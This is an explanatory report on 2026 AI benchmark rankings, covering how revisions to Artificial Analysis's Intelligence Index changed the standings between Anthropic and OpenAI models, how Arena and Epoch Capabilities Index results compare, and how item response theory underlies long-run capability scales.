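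Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored one point more than Opus 4.8, which had come out seven weeks earlier, so Moonshot was at most seven weeks behind Anthropic at that level. No rival had matched Fable 5's score by September 1, 84 days after its release, but GPT-5.6 Sol had come within a point, which is within the margin of error, a month after Fable 5 came out.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cost less than Fable 5, at $1.04 per index task compared with $2.75. It led Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index with 80, against 77 for Fable 5.

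### Arena ratings also converge

Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce an Elo-like rating. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses these ratings to compare the leading labs. In March 2026, Anthropic was rated 1503, xAI 1495, Google 1494 and OpenAI 1481. The top four were 22 points apart, compared with about 97 a year earlier.

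Under the standard Elo formula, a model with a 97-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons, and one with a 22-point lead wins about 53%. So by March, Arena users only slightly preferred the first-placed lab's model to the fourth-placed lab's.

The Intelligence Index was also close at the top that month, but the order was different. Google and OpenAI were tied at 57 after GPT-5.4 came out on March 5, while Anthropic, the leader on Arena, had 53. Stanford's figures may not include GPT-5.4, but OpenAI already scored higher than Anthropic on the index before that release.

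The two measures can disagree because they test different things. On Arena, people ask their own questions and pick the answer they prefer. Two models can score equally well if both handle everyday requests well, even if only one can complete a long technical task. The index uses fixed tasks and mostly checks whether the work is correct. This makes it better at separating models on difficult problems, but its results depend on which tests Artificial Analysis chooses.

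Arena also has weaknesses. Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, found that labs could gain an advantage by testing several variants of a model, and that training on Arena data improves results on Arena-style tests. Some of the convergence may therefore come from labs adapting to Arena.

By July, both measures had the same leader. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 was first in Arena's text, coding and agent rankings on July 7. In the text ranking, Google was seventh and OpenAI tenth. This was before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which closed most of the gap on the index.

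## September to December 2026: revisions that changed the ranking, and a new long-run scale

Artificial Analysis revised the Intelligence Index twice in the first week of September 2026, just after OpenAI released a new top model, GPT-6 Astra. The revisions turned Anthropic's five-point lead into a tie. In October, version 5 of the index put Astra ahead of the Anthropic model it had trailed. Artificial Analysis also moved its charts of scores over time to a new scale, the Progress Index, which doesn't reset when the tests change.

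### GPT-6 Astra goes from eighth place to a tie

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The first independent results were much less impressive. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* scored Astra 61 on version 4.1.1, eighth among 202 models, matching OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Fable 5.1. The French trade publication LeMagIT wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI, another independent tester, had found a major advance.

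Version 4.2 of the index came out on September 4 and version 4.3 on September 7. The two models stayed the same, but their scores did not:

| Index version | Introduced | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | August 6 | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| 4.2 | September 4 | 57 | 55 | 2 |
| 4.3 | September 7 | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| 5.0 | October 27 | 55 or less | 57 | −2 or lower |

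The version 4.2 scores are less certain than the others because the text of the company's announcement gives only the order of the two models. Fable 5.1 scored at most 55 under version 5.0, since it was not in the top three of the ranking published in October and the third-placed model scored 55.

On September 9, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) presented Astra as a joint leader that cost less than half as much to run, at $3.26 per index task compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1.

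### How version 4.2 narrowed the gap

Version 4.2 cut the weight of GDPval-AA v2, the test of office work, from 20% to 10%. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1.

The revision also cut the weight of the simulated bank customer test, τ³-Bench Banking, from 14% to 5%, removed GPQA Diamond, and added AA-Briefcase (15%) and GDP.pdf (10%). According to Artificial Analysis, Astra passed 33.2% of the GDP.pdf tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 26.2%. At a 10% weight, that difference equals 0.7 index points. Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase, so the two new tests together favored Astra by less than 0.7 points. Most of the three-point narrowing must therefore have come from the reduced weight of the older tests, which had given Fable 5.1 its lead.

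There are more published figures for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two were level under version 4.1.1, and Astra was 4 points ahead under version 4.2. These changes explain just under half of the difference:

| Change in version 4.2 | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Effect on Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase added at 15% | About 85 Elo higher | +0.6 |
| GDP.pdf added at 10% | 5 percentage points higher | +0.5 |
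| AA-Omniscience raised from 12% to 15% | 4 points more accurate, hallucination rate 41 points lower | +0.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 cut from 20% to 10% | About 45 Elo lower | +0.2 |

The calculation assumes that 2,000 Elo points cover the full range of both Elo-based tests, as they do for AA-Briefcase today. If so, the lower weight of GDPval-AA added little to Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. The weight of τ³-Bench Banking fell by almost as much, which may explain some of the rest.

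### How version 4.3 produced the tie

Version 4.3 replaced two evaluations that made up 15% of the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 took over from Terminal-Bench 2.1 at 10%, and AutomationBench-AA, a test of workflows across business apps, took over from τ³-Bench Banking at 5%. If the gap is Fable 5.1's score minus Astra's, the effect is:

change in gap = 0.10 × change in the Terminal-Bench gap + 0.05 × change in the workflow-test gap

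Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 at 52.0%. That 7.1-point gap raises Astra's index score by 0.7 points relative to Fable 5.1's. On AutomationBench-AA, Astra scored 68.5%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 66.7% and GLM-5.3 at 62.2%. If those were the top three scores, Fable 5.1 was at least 6.3 points behind Astra, which adds at least another 0.3 index points in Astra's favor.

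The new tests therefore gave Astra an advantage of about 1 point, while the published gap closed by 2. Rounding could account for the difference, since a gap that shrank from 1.4 to 0.4 could appear as a change from 2 to 0. Otherwise, Fable 5.1 must have been ahead on the old tests, where an average lead of about 7 points would have been enough.

### Was the revision fair?

Artificial Analysis released two new versions of the index in four days, which made it a poor record of which lab led in September. On the September 3 index, OpenAI appeared not to have improved on its previous model. By September 7, it was tied for first place. Some commenters online suspected that Artificial Analysis had rushed out new tests because Astra's first score looked wrong.

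OpenAI's launch page featured five benchmarks, and three of them later joined the index: Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench after four days, and Terminal-Bench-Science in October. Labs advertise the tests on which their models do well, so adding these three was likely to help Astra. The overlap isn't evidence of favoritism, since OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both had good reasons to want new, difficult tests. Artificial Analysis also ran the tests itself and used private tasks for AutomationBench-AA.

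Artificial Analysis defends the changes by saying that it had been working on version 5 for months and brought some of them forward because models were improving so quickly. It wanted harder and more realistic tasks, and more private tests. It wrote that each change "stands on its own merits". The argument about private tests is convincing for AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, but it doesn't apply to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public and had the largest known effect on the gap in version 4.3.

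The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a separate index from Epoch AI, supports the view that version 4.1.1 underrated Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lead came largely from mathematics, where it scored a record 170. In software engineering, it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167.

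The new tests may well have made the index more accurate, but even planned changes can come at a bad time. The result would have been easier to trust if Artificial Analysis had announced the new tests and weights before Astra's launch.

### Version 5 changes most of the index

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5.0 on October 27. The new version removed the coding test SciCode, the long-document test AA-LCR and GDPval-AA. It added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, and replaced three other evaluations with revised editions. Only four evaluations, with 35% of the weight, carried over unchanged from version 4.3. For the first time, private tests made up most of the score.

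By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, with GPT-6.1 Sol after only seven days. The new model scored one point below Astra on the index at less than a quarter of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which led version 5.0 of the index with a score of 58. Astra followed with 57, GPT-6.1 Sol with 55 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50.

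Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra depended on how the index weighted its tests. Opus 5.5 led 46% to 42% on FrontierCode, and Astra led 63% to 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each test makes up 15% of the index. Moving FrontierCode's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would shift the gap by 1.2 points in Astra's favor, enough to erase the lead. Opus 5.5 cost about 60% more per task than Astra.

Version 5.0 had a much larger effect on open-weight models. The best of them was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 under version 5.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro did especially badly on two of the new tests, scoring 37% on HLE-Diamond and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with top scores of 68% and 63%.

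Using version 5 would also change which lab led in September. Astra scores at least two points more than Fable 5.1 on that version, so OpenAI would take the lead on September 3 and keep it until Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

Such a chart can't go back very far, because Artificial Analysis rescored few older models. Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of AI progress, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November because version 5 could no longer show the race from 2023. It switched to the ECI.

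### The Progress Index and item response theory

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index on the same day as version 5.0. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as "an item response theory estimate of general capability" across the company's evaluations. The company doesn't appear to have published the exact formula or the list of tests.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. Instead of averaging the scores, it estimates how difficult each test is and how capable each model is at the same time. A common version of the formula is:

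expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. With a slope of 1, it scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 95% if it is three units above.

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard test, and a model released between them has taken both. Each test has a slope of 1.

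| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| Middle | 82% | 18% |
| New | – | 50% |

The old and new models both average 50%, but the middle model's results show that the hard test is three units more difficult than the easy one. The new model is therefore three units more capable than the old one, even though they have never taken the same test. The formula also predicts that the new model would score 95% on the easy test.

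This solves the main problem with using the Intelligence Index as a time series, because the company can add and remove tests without rescoring every old model, as long as enough models have taken both old and new tests. The method also accounts for saturation. In the example, going from three to four units above a test's difficulty raises a model's score only from 95% to 98%, so small gains near the maximum can count as large gains in capability.

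For the same reason, saturated tests provide little information about the best models, so the scale still needs difficult tests. The blogger datamager, who used the same theory to put Artificial Analysis's past results on a single scale, found only two tests that were too hard for the best models. The blogger recommends keeping at least three such tests and not letting any one test supply more than 40% of the measurement.

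### What a single scale assumes

The formula gives each model one number for capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that this is "over-simplified". The method works well if a model that is better at one thing is usually better at everything else. Astra and Fable 5.1 don't fit that pattern, since one leads in mathematics and the other in software engineering. Their order on a single scale depends on how many tests of each kind it includes, much as their order on the Intelligence Index depends on the weights.

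*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives each model four ability scores instead of one, partly because some tests are easy for people but hard for AI models, so the tests have no single order of difficulty. Four scores describe the models better, but determining which lab leads overall requires deciding how to combine them.

The method also assumes that a test is equally difficult for every model of the same capability. This is false if some models saw the questions during training. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, removed suspect tests from a similar scale, built to study how fast AI prices are falling. The ranking of the models hardly changed (correlation 0.998), but the distances between them changed enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a large shift for a trend of 0.73. If the Progress Index behaves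 similarly, it ranks the labs more reliably than it measures the gaps between them.

A long-run scale avoids the sudden jumps between versions of the Intelligence Index, but its past estimates can still change as new results arrive. A new test or model can change the estimated difficulty of an older test, which can then change the estimated capability of every model that took the older test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

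The ECI uses the same approach with tests from many sources. When Epoch AI introduced the method, it combined about 40 benchmarks and roughly 200 models. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later change that improved the uncertainty estimates and let users compare two models directly.

Only the differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI found that when the ECI launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organization METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete about half the time. If that relationship still held, Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 would correspond to a time horizon about a third longer.

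Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 had led the ECI for much longer than three months. Leads on the Intelligence Index were similarly short. GPT-5 led for at most 103 days, from August 7, 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, and no model led for longer than 56 days between then and the end of August 2026.

The ECI also shows a large jump in November 2026. Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, up from Astra's 166 in September and GPT-4's 122. If the old relationship between ECI and time horizon still applies, the 8-point gain since September means a time horizon about three times as long.

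### The latest standings

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index in early December 2026 with a score of 65. OpenAI is second with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The latest scores for the labs with published results are:

| Lab | Best model | Score | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November |
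| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | November |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | November |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | October |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | October |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | October |

Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which scores slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. Meta and SpaceXAI are missing from the table, but neither had a model above 50 in October.

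Anthropic leads OpenAI by 3 points, or between 2 and 4 allowing for rounding. In late October the lead was 1 point, with Opus 5.5 ahead of Astra. Version 5.0.1 came out between the two dates, but it only regraded the physics test CritPt, so the comparison is reasonably fair. After October, Fable 5.2 widened the lead to 8 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra then cut it to 3.

GPT-6.2 Astra is still ahead of Fable 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Fable 5.2 leads on CritPt, factual recall and HLE-Diamond.

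The gap between first and third place has shrunk because Google improved faster than the other two labs. Google ranked seventh when version 4.2 came out in September. In late October it was third, 8 points behind Anthropic, and by mid-November it was within 5 points.
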